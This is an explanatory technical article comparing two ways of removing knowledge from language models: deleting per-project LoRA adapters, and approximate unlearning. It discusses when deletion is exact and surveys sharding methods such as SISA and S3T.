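# Deleting a compartment's adapter versus approximate unlearning as ways to remove knowledge from a language model

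## Compartments, adapters and the meaning of removal

Adapter deletion and approximate unlearning are two ways to remove knowledge that a language model learned in training. Adapter deletion has to be planned before training. The organisation stores each body of sensitive knowledge in its own adapter, a small file of extra weights, and destroys that file when the knowledge must be removed. Approximate unlearning doesn't require this planning. The organisation trains everything into one model and later adjusts the model's weights until it stops showing the unwanted knowledge.

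In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace the word "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang and link most of the early work to data protection rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Under these rules, people can ask a company to erase their data, possibly after the company has trained a model on it. Trade secrets raise much the same problem inside a single organisation.

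An AI lab may run several secret research projects at once, using research agents, which are language models that read documents, write code and run experiments. The agents need a project's results to work on it, but the lab does not want those results to turn up in another team's work. Labs already separate their human staff this way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on a Financial Times report, OpenAI gives employees access only to projects they are cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". The people building the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to it.

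The lab in this example extends the practice to its agents. Each project is a compartment, a body of knowledge that only named people or agents may use, and the lab trains one adapter on each compartment's documents. The design goes back at least to *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates it with a hospital. When a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what the average cardiac visit costs, the cardiologist's answer draws on an adapter that holds patient records, and the finance officer's on one that holds payroll and supply costs. Eventually a researcher leaves the lab or a project closes, and somebody asks for the knowledge to be "removed".

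### The low-rank adapter

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific body of text. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. Suppose a lab fine-tunes one model on the documents of five projects, shuffled together. Each training step adjusts the weights left by the previous step, so the effect of one project's documents depends on the other four projects and on the order of all the documents. Afterwards, nobody can identify which weights hold the knowledge from one project. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where each entry has a known location and an administrator can delete it.

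The low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps the new weights apart from the old ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it to save memory and storage, with no thought of secrecy. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies the vector of numbers passing through a layer. Call one such pretrained matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns an addition to it:

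W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but its rank is at most r, so it can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. B starts at zero, so when training begins the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model, the shared pretrained model to which the lab attaches all its adapters. Training changes only A and B.

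An adapter is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only two of the matrices in each attention layer, and the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By their count, a hundred adapted models would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

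Deletion would also work without low rank, because a lab that fully fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for every project could delete a copy just as cleanly. Low rank makes the separation practical, since one base model stays in memory and the lab swaps small adapters in and out as requests arrive. The separation is lost if the lab adds BA to W₀ to save computing time.

### Ending access, removing influence, preventing recovery

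A request to "remove" a project's knowledge can mean that one person should lose access to it, that the model should keep no trace of the data, or that nobody should ever be able to recover the knowledge. These aims require different actions, only some of which involve destroying anything.

When a researcher leaves, the lab wants to revoke access for that person and any agent working on their behalf, while the rest of the team carries on. Adapters make this easy. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a surrounding system checks who the user is, looks up which security domains that user may see, and activates only the adapters for those domains. Deleting one entry from the lookup table, which the user cannot see or edit, ends the access, and the adapter works as before for everyone else. The paper holds that "access control is absolute",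 meaning that a system either achieves it or does not, and therefore rejects probabilistic protection. Withholding an adapter meets this standard better than instructing a model not to reveal what it knows, because no prompt can draw on weights that take no part in the computation.

Fleshman and colleagues measured the effect of withholding an adapter, which leaves it intact and available to users with permission. They gave models the first half of a document and computed perplexity on the second half. Higher perplexity means the text was harder for the model to predict. Mistral-7B's perplexity was 1.9 with the right adapter and 28.2 when the system barred that adapter and used the next most relevant one. For three other models, perplexity rose by a factor of about four to twenty-two.

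Revoking access to an adapter does not remove its knowledge, even when access depends on a secret key. LOCKET, the system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), sends a request to the revealing adapter only if the request carries a secret key token. The key controls which adapter answers and does not affect what that adapter has learned. If someone steals a key, the remedy is to issue a new one, which leaves the adapter unchanged.

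The word "removed" can be misleading in serving software. When an operator unloads an adapter from vLLM, a program for running language models, the server replies that the adapter was "removed successfully", according to vLLM's documentation, *LoRA Adapters*. The adapter is no longer loaded in the running server, but its file is still on disk. If an optional plugin is switched on, the server looks for any adapter name it does not recognise in a local directory or in cloud storage and loads what it finds, so the next request that names an unloaded adapter can reload it. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* explains that Dynamo, the company's own serving system, also keeps downloaded adapters in a cache.

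When a project closes, however, the lab may have to delete its adapter. Suppose the lab built the project on a partner's data, under a contract that forbids keeping anything trained on that data. Unloading the adapter for every user removes the data's influence from the running model, but the lab still holds weights trained on the data. To remove the influence from everything it holds, the lab must destroy every copy of the adapter so that nobody can load it again. If the lab had instead trained shared weights on the data, it would have no separate file to destroy and would have to choose between retraining and approximate unlearning.

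Deleting the adapter is necessary to make the knowledge impossible to recover, but far from sufficient, since anyone who kept the project's documents can train the adapter again, and the departed researcher remembers the results. Even for the file alone, "impossible" is too strong. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to wiping storage, defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". One technique in the guide is cryptographic erase, in which the owner of an encrypted file destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. This would suit an adapter copied across many backup disks, provided every copy was encrypted and no copy of the key survives.

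### The reference model

To tell whether a data set's influence is gone, one needs to know what the model would be like without it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) set out the standard terms in *Position*. The full training data D consists of the forget set F, whose influence has to be removed, and the retain set R, which is everything else. The reference model is what training on R alone would have produced. For the lab, F is the closed project's documents, and R is the base model's training text together with the documents of every other project.

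The reference model never saw the project, but it may still work out part of the secret method if public papers come close to it. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the standard definition of unlearning requires removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. They would call this "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned from examples outside the forget set. The two are the same when the forget set contains every training example of the concept. A lab that uses compartments relies on having sorted its documents that completely, and a single memo about the project in the general training text would break that assumption.

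Exact unlearning produces a model identical to the reference model, but "identical" has a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, the weights match bit for bit those that training on the retain set R would have given. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, comes close to this when it requires that the result be indistinguishable from the retrained model in its parameters. However, training involves chance. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs on R with different seeds produce slightly different weights, and there is no single reference model to match.

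Hence the distributional form. Write Θ_R for the random model that comes out of training on R, Θ′ for the one that comes out of the unlearning procedure, and ℒ for the probability distribution of each. Exact unlearning then requires

ℒ(Θ′) = ℒ(Θ_R)

Under the distributional definition, the procedure is as likely as retraining to produce a model in any given set of possible models. No single model file can confirm this, because the claim compares two procedures, whereas a claim that two models are bit-identical can be checked by comparing their files. Adapter deletion can meet the stricter, bit-identical standard under certain conditions, because the weights of the remaining base model never changed. Bogen and colleagues avoid the word "exact" because readers may take it to mean that a method can perfectly unlearn anything. The guarantee covers identified training data and does not extend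 to general patterns that the model could have learned elsewhere.

Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality by changing the trained weights so that the model behaves roughly like the reference model, which takes less computation than retraining. The general definition requires Dist(ℒ(Θ′), ℒ(Θ_R)) ≤ τ for a chosen measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance τ. A popular version is based on differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a result reveals about any single record. For every set S of possible models, it requires Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ, and the same with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. When both are zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning. Some methods have a proven bound of this kind, but Bogen and colleagues point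 out that nearly all of them come from supervised learning, where a model sorts inputs into fixed classes, and do not carry over directly to generative models. Most algorithms called unlearning in language models have no such bound.

### Removal and suppression

Many of those algorithms are not designed to match the reference model. Yoon and colleagues sort them by method: lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling the model's internal representations of a topic, overwriting one fact with another, training the model to reply that it does not know, or leaving the weights alone and filtering the output. All of these suppress the expression of knowledge. For a deletion duty, removal means that the forget set no longer influences the weights.

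When asked about the closed project, the reference model may offer a sensible partial guess from public knowledge, while a model with refusal training declines to answer. A benchmark that scores forgetting by how little the answer overlaps with the true one will rank the refusal higher, even though the refusing model has moved away from the reference. Yoon and colleagues criticize much current practice for this, and they cite experiments in which a paraphrase, a translation or a little further fine-tuning brought back supposedly forgotten material.

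Their best example involves skill rather than facts. A developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces it had no right to use, and then has to make the model unlearn them. The model can fail every question in that data set and still solve other hard problems with the reasoning ability it gained there. This problem would be acute for the lab's research agents, because a project on better training methods may make them better at designing experiments in general. Unless the reference model would have had the same ability, the project still influences the agents, and a quiz on the project's facts won't detect that influence.

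Removing information from a model does not guarantee its suppression either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. Even if a developer removes every document that contains the number and retrains the model, the model may still produce it, because it has learned how phone numbers look. Similarly, after a lab deletes an adapter, its agents may still work out the closed project's method on their own. To prevent that, the lab also needs a filter or refusal training. But a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so some information about the secret must stay in the system, a problem Bogen and colleagues note for copyrighted characters.

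## Why deleting an adapter can be exact, and on what conditions

A model cannot depend on documents that played no part in its training. Deleting an adapter can therefore leave exactly the reference model, without retraining, if the lab kept the project's documents from influencing any trained weight outside that adapter.

### The argument

Suppose the lab has n compartments. Write D₀ for the base model's training text, Dⱼ for the documents of compartment j, and s₀ and sⱼ for the random seeds of the training runs. If W₀ now stands for all the base weights together, the base model is the output of some training procedure f:

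W₀ = f(D₀, s₀)

The lab finishes the base model before it uses any project's documents. For each compartment it then loads W₀, freezes it and trains a new adapter. Let Δⱼ stand for all the A and B matrices in adapter j:

Δⱼ = g(W₀, Dⱼ, sⱼ)

Suppose project k closes. Its documents, Dₖ, do not appear in the equation for W₀ or for any other adapter, since each of those adapters is computed only from W₀, its own project's documents and a seed. The only stored object that depends on Dₖ is therefore Δₖ.

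The lab stores the base model and the adapters as separate files, so the whole system is the list (W₀, Δ₁, …, Δₙ). Deleting Δₖ leaves the other files unchanged. A lab that never trained on project k but did everything else the same way, with the same seeds, would compute W₀ and the other n − 1 adapters from the same inputs and get the same files. The system that remains after deletion is therefore bit-for-bit identical to the reference model.

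A lab that wants the bit-identical version should fix a separate random seed for each adapter. If a single random number generator serves all the training jobs in turn, leaving out project k changes the numbers that later adapters receive, and those adapters would then match the reference only in distribution.

The argument holds however much Dₖ influences the adapter. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that differential privacy only bounds the influence of each record, and that a bound of zero would stop a model from learning anything. Compartments avoid this dilemma because the adapter can learn as much from Dₖ as training allows, and deleting its file removes everything it learned.

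### The conditions

The argument holds only if the lab trains and stores its models in a particular way.

1. The base weights and their optimizer state stay frozen while the lab trains on a project. Otherwise the equation W₀ = f(D₀, s₀) is false, because Dₖ has also shaped W₀. The optimizer state includes the running averages of past gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for each weight. If averages from project k carry over into a later round of base training, they steer that round even when the weights themselves are clean.
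2. The lab does not merge adapter k into the base weights or into another adapter. The argument treats the system as a list of separate files, and after a merge there is no separate Δₖ to strike off.
3. The compartments share no trainable part. A router that learns from every project's documents which adapter to use, or a single A matrix common to all adapters, depends on Dₖ and survives the deletion. It is then false that only Δₖ depends on Dₖ.
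4. The data are disjoint. The claim that Dₖ plays no part in W₀ or in the other adapters assumes that none of its documents also sits in D₀ or in another project's folder.
5. The lab trains the other adapters independently of adapter k. The equation Δⱼ = g(W₀, Dⱼ, sⱼ) has no place for Δₖ among the inputs. It fails if adapter j starts as a copy of adapter k, or if the lab trains it on text that adapter k helped to write.

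Setting the base model's gradients to zero is not enough to freeze it, because AdamW, a version of Adam, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, a paper on exact deletion from language models, warns that this shrinkage and the optimizer's internal counters can change a model even without a data gradient. If the lab lets AdamW keep updating the base weights while it trains adapter k, W₀ will depend on how many steps that training took. The number of steps reveals almost nothing about the project, but the base weights will no longer match the reference.

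Some adapter methods, unlike standard LoRA, change the base weights. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) starts the adapter from two precomputed matrices, B\* and A\*, and replaces the base weights W with W − B\*A\* so that the model's behaviour is unchanged at the start. Deleting the adapter later therefore leaves W − B\*A\*, not the original W. If B\* and A\* were computed from a project's documents, the remaining weights still depend on those documents. The method is meant for approximate unlearning, but a lab that used the same initialization for its compartments would have to store the subtraction in the adapter's file and leave W unchanged for deletion to be exact.

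Bourtoule and colleagues faced the problem of shared parts in their own system, which combines the predictions of several models. They considered training a controller to learn which model to trust on each input, but decided that the modest gain in accuracy did not justify retraining the controller whenever somebody asked for some of its training data to be removed. A hand-written table of permissions, like the one in the design by Jayaraman and colleagues, is not trained, so it cannot learn anything from a project.

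Independence is harder to judge for hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the adapter's rank. If the lab tests several settings on project k's documents and uses the best ones for every adapter, the other adapters depend on Dₖ through those settings. Bourtoule and colleagues define retraining with hyperparameters held fixed, so the guarantee still holds under their definition. This is reasonable for most secrets, since a few settings can carry very little information. It is less reasonable when the secret project is about training methods, because the project may have discovered a better learning-rate schedule, and every adapter trained with that schedule would benefit from the secret.

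### Guarantee G2

The first version of *Unlearning at Scale*, from August 2025, states the result formally as Guarantee G2. The paper is about requests to erase personal data, and its "cohorts" correspond to compartments. Under G2, deleting a cohort's adapter removes that cohort's influence exactly if the base is frozen and the cohort's data trained only that adapter. The guarantee is limited to the adapter phase of training, so it does not cover what the base model learned from a record that was also in its own training text.

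Abdullah X proves G2 but does not test it experimentally. The main experiment in the 2025 version uses a toy model, tiny-gpt2, to test a different method, which replays a logged training run without the unwanted records. A 2026 revision repeats the replay on real language models. In the largest, all of the roughly 2.8 billion weights were identical to those from a separate reference run. The code also includes experiments with one LoRA adapter per cohort, but the revision only lists them and reports no results.

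The paper is therefore no evidence that anybody's adapter deletion works in practice. The missing experiment does not weaken the mathematics, since G2 follows from which data each file depends on, regardless of the model's size. But an experiment could catch a software mistake, such as a layer that the developers thought they had frozen but hadn't.

### Tuning after the deletion

The procedure that accompanies G2 also recommends a short round of tuning on retained data after the adapter is deleted. Whether this is safe depends on what the tuning uses and which weights it changes.

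Tuning produces new weights from starting weights, data and a seed. If Dₖ influenced none of those inputs, tuning cannot reintroduce information from Dₖ. But tuning does change the files, so the system no longer matches the one that would have existed without project k, which would never have needed tuning. It instead matches a reference system that went through the same tuning. A lab that has promised its partner the bit-identical version should skip this step.

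Information about the project can also re-enter through the inputs to later tuning. To keep quality steady, the lab might tune the remaining system to imitate answers it gave before the deletion, some of which came from adapter k. Or the lab might keep tuning until the system does badly enough on a quiz about the project, which makes the length of the tuning depend on Dₖ. The quiz lets through far less information than copied answers do, but the result is still no longer a function of retained data alone.

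The worst mistake would be to tune the shared base, W₀, on documents from the remaining projects. W₀ would then depend on those documents, so deleting the adapter of any project whose documents were used would no longer be exact. The earlier deletion of project k's adapter would still be exact, because nothing from project k returns to the model. Tuning would also leave the remaining adapters on a different base from the one they were fitted to.

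Deleting an adapter usually leaves nothing for the tuning to repair. If each request activates a single adapter, deleting adapter k does not change the other adapters' outputs. If the system combines several adapters for one request, combinations that included adapter k may perform worse without it. The lab can then tune each remaining adapter on its own project's documents without changing the base model.

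### Removing influence and removing knowledge

After an exact deletion, Dₖ has no influence on any remaining weight, but the remaining system may still contain the same knowledge, learned from other data. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. Leaving the studio's images out of training excluded their influence as completely as exact deletion would have, but the model can still draw the character on request because it appeared in people's personal photographs, the only source of it in the training data.

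Research results are especially at risk of being rediscovered after deletion. A phone number is arbitrary, so a model without a source can guess it only by luck, but a finding about how to train models is a fact about the world that other people can discover too. Much of what led the lab's researchers to the finding is probably in published papers, which the base model has also trained on. A capable agent may be able to work out the rest.

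Suppose the base model finds the closed project's method in 4 out of 100 attempts, and in 90 out of 100 with the adapter. Exact deletion brings the figure back to 4, but does not guarantee zero. If the lab later moves to a stronger base model, the figure might rise to 30 even if nobody broke a rule or kept a file. It could also rise if a rival group published the method and the next base model trained on the paper.

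A user can also supply part of the secret. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a user prompts a model with known facts about a person and the model infers that person's health from what it learned about similar people. They relate this to "ununlearning", Shumailov and colleagues' term for removed knowledge coming back through the prompt. At the lab, a researcher who remembers half of the method could type it in and ask an agent to work out the rest.

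Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition, writing that a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer from the retained data if those data contain the information. An organisation that wants the model to stay silent anyway has a different goal and needs a policy on outputs. They also expect the opposite error, in which a model that has lost the evidence invents a plausible but false answer. So an agent's confident talk about the closed project, whether right or wrong, does not show that the deletion failed.

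The lab can find out in advance how much of the secret will survive deletion by switching adapter k off and testing the remaining model, which is the reference model. Yoon and colleagues recommend that developers who cannot afford to retrain a large model compare with the best available substitute, such as the last checkpoint from before the forget set entered training. With compartments, the lab can test the reference model itself at any time. If the base model alone guesses the method more often than the partner will accept, the lab learns this before it signs anything. A high score could also mean that project documents accidentally got into the base model's training text, so the lab should rule that out first.

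Exact deletion can also remove more than the lab wants. Any general skill at designing experiments that the agents learned from the project's documents is stored in the adapter, so deleting the adapter removes that skill too. If the lab tries to keep the skill and remove only the facts, it is no longer doing exact unlearning, and its partner might reasonably object that the skill came from the partner's data.

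### Duplicates in another compartment

Teams in an organisation often share documents, so more than one adapter may train on the same report. If project k wrote a report on a new way of testing models, another team that used the same tests might copy it into its own folder, and that team's adapter would then train on it. That adapter can still reproduce the report after the lab deletes adapter k.

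Whether the guarantee has failed depends on how the lab defined the forget set. If the forget set is "the contents of folder k", the deletion was exact but helped the partner little, because the other team's adapter was also trained on the report. If the forget set is the partner's documents wherever they are stored, the adapters' training data were never disjoint, and the lab must also delete the other team's adapter or retrain it without the report. A contract that forbids keeping anything trained on the partner's data clearly requires the second definition.

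Duplication can be deliberate. Bourtoule and colleagues assign each training record to only one of their models, so removing the record affects only that model. They also consider copying useful records to several models to strengthen each one, but note that every copy adds to the work of removing a record later. A lab will be tempted to do the same with background material that several teams need. It can avoid the copies by giving that material its own compartment, which each of those teams may use.

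A computer can easily find identical files by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the contents, but paraphrases are much harder to find. A slide deck may restate the report's main result, or a weekly summary may mention it in one line. Bogen and colleagues find that deciding what to leave out of a retraining run involves "difficult, if not arbitrary" trade-offs. A developer who removes the in-copyright images of Spiderman, for example, still has to decide whether to remove photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Adapters don't settle such questions, so the lab has to answer them when it sorts its documents. If the other team reached the same result by its own work, however, its notes belong to the retain set, and its adapter may keep giving the answer.

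### Retraining and SISA

Retraining from scratch is more general than deleting an adapter. It exactly removes any forget set, even a single page from the base model's training text, whereas deleting an adapter works only for groups of documents that the lab separated beforehand. But each retraining takes as much compute as the original training, while deleting an adapter requires no training.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA to reduce the cost of retraining. It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard with no exchange of information, and combines the models' outputs by vote. Each model is trained on its shard one slice at a time, with a checkpoint saved before each new slice. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the checkpoint saved just before the record's slice was added. The guarantee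 of exact removal rests on the same reasoning as adapter deletion: the other models never depended on the record.

Splitting the data into shards means that each model learns from less of it, which can lower accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight removal requests on Purchase, a fairly simple classification task, 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large and difficult image collection, the same arrangement was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. The loss was much smaller when the models did not have to learn everything from their own shards. When the researchers adapted a model pretrained on ImageNet to a smaller image collection in ten shards, top-5 accuracy fell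 by less than one point. An adapter on a shared language model works in a similar way, since the base model supplies the general ability and the adapter has to learn only what is particular to the project.

SISA is also designed for a different kind of request, the removal of single records scattered across the data. Such a request usually removes only part of a shard, so the shard's model has to be retrained on the rest. When a whole project closes, the entire shard is deleted and no data is left in it to retrain on. Bourtoule and colleagues moved partly towards this by grouping the records that people were most likely to withdraw, so that fewer shards would need retraining.

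Recent surveys describe exact unlearning as largely impractical for language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls it computationally infeasible for large models and SISA's overhead prohibitive at that scale. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls SISA-style training rarely practical because it needs special training pipelines and far more storage. These are fair objections to training many copies of a large model, or to removing arbitrary records from its pretraining data. They apply much less to compartments, which share one large model and add only small adapters. Compartments still need a special pipeline, though, and a lab cannot add it after the original training. Bogen and colleagues note that this limit applies to exact methods generally.

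## Tests of adapter deletion, and the cost of removing less than a whole compartment

Experiments can measure how much a model loses when it can no longer use an adapter, although no experiment can establish that adapter deletion is exact. The AdapterSwap paper reports such measurements. It also addresses the withdrawal of a single document, as opposed to the closure of a whole project. The adapter trained on that document has usually been trained on thousands of others as well.

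### The AdapterSwap experiments

Fleshman and colleagues took about 1.06 million pages from 21 websites, including booking.com, npr.org and the PLOS journals, and treated each site as a compartment. They trained one rank-64 adapter per site, with ten passes over its pages, and repeated this on four base models of about seven billion parameters each. They scored every test by the model's perplexity on the second half of a page. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words).

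The removal test took pages out of a site's collection, retrained the adapter on the rest, and compared perplexity on the removed pages before and after. The access test kept every page and varied which adapters were available. A retriever, a small model that picks the best-matching adapter for each query, chose either from all 21 adapters or from all except the right one.

| Base model | Before removal | After removal | With access | Without access |
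|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 13.4 | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 25.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 15.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Perplexity is a little lower before removal than with access because the removal test always used the right adapter, whereas the retriever found it for only 69% to 81% of queries.

After the removal, the model used an adapter that had never trained on the removed pages. Its perplexity on them is therefore what the reference model's would be, and it should have risen unless the software was faulty. The size of the rise shows how closely the old adapters had memorised their pages. It does not prove exact removal, because a model that retains the pages' content can have perplexity just as high. In Fleshman and colleagues' own results, averaging the two best-matching adapters raised Gemma's perplexity to 588, even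 though the right adapter was one of the two for 82% of queries. Its perplexity was only 25.8 when the pages were gone from the adapter.

The figures without access need care too, because they come from a model using another site's adapter, and the wrong adapter can itself make predictions worse. Gemma scored 25.8 with a retrained adapter for the right site and 68.0 with an adapter for a different site. Neither test includes the base model alone, which is what the lab would have to use on a closed project's documents after deleting the project's adapter.

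The base models may also have been trained on these pages already. Fleshman and colleagues took the pages from C4, a filtered collection of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Falcon's developers trained it mostly on text from the same archive, and the other three models' training data probably overlap with that archive too. Retraining an adapter does not remove what the base model learned from a page. A lab could avoid this problem by testing with documents invented after the base model was trained and comparing the results with those of the base model alone.

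Removing part of a compartment means retraining its adapter, which Fleshman and colleagues estimate takes up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. The saving depends on the size of the compartment. The smallest site supplied 10,630 pages, about 1% of the total, and the largest supplied 85,647, about 8%. If training time is proportional to the number of pages, retraining to remove one page from the largest site would be only about 12 times faster than fine-tuning on everything again.

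### Removing one document

Suppose project k has 3,000 documents and the partner withdraws one of them. The lab has to delete the adapter, and then either lose what the adapter learned from the other 2,999 documents or train a new one on them. The new adapter has to start from the base model, not from the old adapter's weights. The lab also needs to have kept the other documents, which it might have preferred to destroy after training. Until the new adapter is ready, the project's agents have to work without one.

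Smaller adapters make this cheaper. SISA, the method that Bourtoule and colleagues designed for removing single records, can be applied inside a compartment: the lab splits the 3,000 documents into 20 shards of 150 and trains an adapter on each. One withdrawal then means retraining on 149 documents. The advantage shrinks quickly when several withdrawals arrive together. With S shards and B withdrawals that fall on them at random, a given shard escapes any one withdrawal with probability 1 − 1/S and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^B. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

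S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^B)

a formula that Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, use to show the limits of sharding. For 20 withdrawals over 20 shards, (19/20)^20 is about 0.358, so the lab has to retrain 12.8 shards on average. Withdrawing less than 1% of the documents means retraining 64% of the compartment. With 60 withdrawals the average is 19.1 shards, which is nearly everything.

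The lab could use 200 shards instead. Twenty withdrawals would then hit about 19.1 shards on average, which together hold less than 10% of the documents. But each adapter would have only 15 documents to learn from, and the lab would have to combine 200 adapters to answer a question about the project as a whole. The amount of retraining also depends on where the withdrawals fall. With 20 shards, 20 withdrawals could hit every shard. But if all 20 documents came from one supplier and the lab had put that supplier's documents in their own shard, it could delete just one adapter.

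SISA's slices shorten retraining within a shard because the developer can resume from the checkpoint saved before the affected slice was added. Each stage of training adds one slice and repeats the earlier ones. With four slices, removing data from slice 4 means repeating only the last stage, while removing data from slice 1 means retraining the shard from the start.

The average saving is modest. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, stage j takes j units of work, and a withdrawal from slice i forces the developer to repeat stages i to L, where L is the number of slices. The average share of work repeated is (2L + 1)/(3L), which is 75% for four slices and never falls below two-thirds. If training uses each document only once, the average share approaches one half as the number of slices grows.

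Slicing also increases the number of files, since 20 shards of 50 slices need 1,000 checkpoints. If each checkpoint is 35 megabytes, the size Hu and colleagues measured for a GPT-3 adapter, the total is 35 gigabytes, compared with 350 terabytes for 1,000 full copies of GPT-3. When somebody withdraws a document, the lab has to destroy the final adapter and every checkpoint saved after the document's slice entered training.

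### Switching off layers instead of retraining

With SISA, a company has to choose between retraining as soon as a deletion request arrives and running an older checkpoint until it retrains. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) proposes S3T, which does most of the work before the model is deployed.

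S3T gives each slice its own part of the adapter. The developer first trains the LoRA weights in the model's last layer on slice 1, with the LoRA weights in all other layers switched off. The developer then freezes the last layer's LoRA weights, trains the second-to-last layer's on slices 1 and 2, and continues down through the model. The weights trained at stage i therefore depend only on slices 1 to i. If someone withdraws a document from slice 3, the developer switches off the LoRA weights from stage 3 onwards and keeps those from stages 1 and 2.

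A withdrawal from slice 1 would still switch off everything, so S3T trains several versions with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the developer might use the orders (1, 2, 3, 4), (4, 1, 2, 3), (3, 4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4, 1). After a withdrawal from slice 1, the first version is useless, but the last still works with what it learned from slices 2, 3 and 4. After a further withdrawal from slice 2, the third version is best, because it keeps what it learned from slices 3 and 4. Each slice comes first in one of the versions, so the shard has a working model until withdrawals have hit all four slices, whereas SISA without retraining loses a shard after any withdrawal from slice 1.

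Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that having more versions than slices increases the expected number of requests the system can handle before it needs retraining from scratch by at most a constant factor. Extra versions do make it more likely that a good one survives. On two image collections, with five shards of four slices, SISA ran out of working models after about 40 requests. S3T with four versions lasted longer, and its accuracy stayed close to that of S3T with all 24 possible orders. Over 1,000 requests on one of these collections, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to process deletions, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. These figures exclude the time spent training the extra versions at the start.

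These deletion tests used image classifiers. For language models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested only whether training in slices hurts quality, and it mostly didn't. Llama-2-7B trained in slices scored 43.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 43.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse on a test of truthfulness, scoring 43.0 compared with 46.3.

S3T removes all influence of the withdrawn document, but the result is not quite the reference model. The reference model would have learned from every remaining document, including the others in slice 3 and everything in slice 4. S3T stops using the documents in those two slices, so the lab avoids retraining but loses what the model learned from them. Switching weights off is only revocation, so if the partner's contract requires deletion, the lab has to erase the affected weights from every version it trained.

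### Making the removable unit smaller

Giving each document its own removable weights would avoid this choice. *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a method that confines the training updates from each text sequence to a small set of parameters. An operator can then remove any combination of documents immediately, or include a document for one query and leave it out for another in the same batch. This would suit the lab well, since one agent might have permission to use only part of a project.

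Grimes and colleagues describe the unlearning performance as "empirically strong" on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, but strong test scores do not prove that the unlearning is exact. Giving each document separate parameters is not enough for exactness if the documents train together. If document A's parameters are active while the lab trains document B's, B's parameters adjust to what A's already supply, and that adjustment remains after A's are deleted. To avoid this, the lab would have to train each document's parameters as if the other documents did not exist, and the model could then learn little from training on them together.

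The same difficulty is easier to see in MUNKEY, an image classifier from *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026). MUNKEY stores an entry for each training image in an external memory. Each entry has a key, which a frozen encoder computes from the image, and a short vector that training adjusts. To classify a new image, MUNKEY finds the entries with the most similar keys, runs the classifier once with each entry's vector, and averages the results. Removing a training image means deleting its entry, which takes practically no time. The approximate unlearning methods in the comparison took between 106 seconds and 32 minutes on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The operator needs only the image's identifier to delete its entry, whereas a lab that retrains an adapter must have kept the remaining documents.

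But the classifier's own weights are trained on all the images, including those that may later be withdrawn. To discourage the classifier from memorising individual images, Laguna and colleagues randomly hide either the image or its memory vector during training. They say this encourages the separation but does not formally guarantee it, and they classify MUNKEY as an approximate method.

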